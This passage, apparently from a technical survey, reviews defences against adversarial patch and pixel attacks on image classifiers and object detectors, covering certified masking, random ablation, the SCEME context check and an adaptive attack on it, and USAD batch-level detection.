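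The proof would also have to cover every mask the attacker could choose. The contest's limits allow more than 10^1,600 masks, too many to check one by one, so the proof would need an argument that covers many of them at once.

Recent work on masking certificates addresses other gaps. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees an alarm for harmful patched versions of a certified image. HiCert can certify many images that earlier methods couldn't because the network mislabelled them or gave their masked copies different labels. Its guarantee covers labels but not a detector's boxes. *MRCert* (2026) deals with certification while a system is in use, when the image may already contain a patch. ObjectSeeker's certification needs the clean image and the correct box, so it can measure robustness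 on a test set but can't certify a new photograph.

### Certificates for any k changed pixels

Random ablation was developed for classifiers. It assumes only that the attacker changes at most k pixels, which can form any shape and need not be connected. The defence makes many copies of the image, each showing m randomly chosen pixels with the rest blanked out. A classifier labels every copy, and the defence returns the most common label.

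A changed pixel can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If the winning label has a share p of the votes and changed pixels are visible in a share Δ of the copies, the attacker can take away at most Δ. The label is therefore safe if p − Δ is greater than one half. (In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

This condition is hard to meet at the AnalytiCup's budget. When 2% of the pixels have changed, a copy with m visible pixels contains no changed pixels with a probability of about 0.98^m. Even if the classifier gave every copy the same label, m could be at most 34, since 0.98^35 is below one half. The classifier would have to recognise the content of a 250,000-pixel photograph from 34 of its pixels. If the winning label had only 80% of the votes, m could be at most 17.

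The defence can leave more of the image visible when the attacker changes fewer pixels, but even with 100 changed pixels the limit is about 1,700 visible pixels, or 0.7% of the image. Its guarantee covers changed pixels in any shape, but accuracy falls because the classifier receives so little of the image. ObjectSeeker can leave half the image visible at a time because it assumes that the changed pixels lie together. Ablation would be even harder to use with a detector, which has to place a box as well as name the object.

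### Checking whether the results fit the scene

Context checks look for results that don't make sense together, such as a speed limit sign where the rest of the scene suggests a stop sign. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents SCEME, a context check for Faster R-CNN. SCEME links all the proposed regions into a network and updates each region's features using the other regions and the whole scene. A region's context profile consists of its own features and a record of how the other regions influenced them.

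SCEME then passes the profile to an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reproduce its input. Each class, including background, has its own autoencoder, trained only on ordinary images. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the speed limit autoencoder receives a profile unlike those it was trained on and reproduces it badly, so SCEME flags the region.

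SCEME detected vanishing attacks on VOC images with an AUC of 0.981. The AUC is the probability that an attacked region gets a higher error than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Without the record of influences, the AUC was still 0.976, so most of this success came from each region's own features, although these also reflect some of the surroundings through the receptive field. The record of influences helped more against mislabelling, where adding it raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.938.

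An attack that hides every object leaves such checks with little to compare. A simpler method checks whether the reported objects usually occur together, so it has no pairs to examine when the detector reports nothing. Li and colleagues couldn't apply it to vanishing attacks. SCEME can still compare the proposed regions, but if they all look like background, they are consistent with one another. Its tests altered only one object or area at a time, so the other objects still provided context. In general, SCEME worked better when the detector proposed more regions for the attacked object.

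Those results come from attackers who ignored the check. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, designed an adaptive attack on SCEME in three steps:

1. Change the image until the detector gives the false result the attacker wants.
2. Adjust the context profiles directly until the autoencoders reproduce them well.
3. Change the image again so that the detector produces both the false result and the adjusted profiles.

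The second step is necessary because SCEME's autoencoders are separate from the detector, so the attacker can't compute one gradient through both. Yin and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 10% of clean images caused a false alarm. The table shows the results for vanishing attacks. The last column is the product of the first two rates, because the second rate was measured only on attacks that hid the object.

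| Images | Attack | Hid the object | Then avoided the alarm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Ordinary | 98.6% | 30.1% | 30% |
| | Adaptive | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86% |
| COCO | Ordinary | 97.3% | 11.2% | 11% |
| | Adaptive | 90.8% | 75.5% | 69% |

An attacker without access to the defender's networks did almost as well on VOC by training a separate detector and autoencoders on similar images. These attacks hid 85.3% of the objects, and 86.6% of the successful attacks did not trigger the alarm.

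ADC makes faint changes across the whole image, so its results don't show that an attack with a small pixel budget could also evade the check. In a test closer to that setting, Yin and colleagues allowed changes only inside the target object's box. The attack still hid 88.6% of the VOC objects, and 89.3% of those successes evaded the check. They explain that hiding an object generally doesn't violate the context, whereas adding a false one usually does. A sparse attacker would still need to mislead the detector and evade the autoencoders with the same few pixels.

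### Looking for attacks across a batch of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images could come from the same source as a set of clean images. It uses features from the last layers of a classifier and measures two properties.

The first property is how widely the features spread. The method's kernel gives two identical feature vectors a similarity of 1, so the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between different images. If that average is 0.6 for the clean images and 0.5 for the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and the difference is 0.1. The second property is how the features vary when the method adds random noise to each image. The method uses this property because attacked images often lie close to the boundary between two classes.

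To decide whether a difference is large enough to raise an alarm, the method pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the difference for each split. If the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean batches, the method raises an alarm when the original difference is greater than 95% of the random ones.

USAD's tests include attacks that limit the L-infinity or L2 norm of the change. With changes of at most 4/255, the method detected nearly every batch of ten attacked images. Such changes are faint, so the result may not hold for an attack that changes a few pixels strongly. Zhou and colleagues also report that USAD withstood an adaptive attack. All these tests used classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A classifier summarises the whole image in one list of features, whereas a detector works with many positions. A change that hides one small object might barely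 affect a summary of the whole image.

The method can flag a batch as suspicious but cannot identify which image caused the alarm, and an ordinary change in the incoming images can also trigger it. It also needs enough attacked images in each batch. The lowest share tested in mixed batches was 20%, or two images in ten, whereas an attacker who alters one photograph in fifty produces a share of only 2%.
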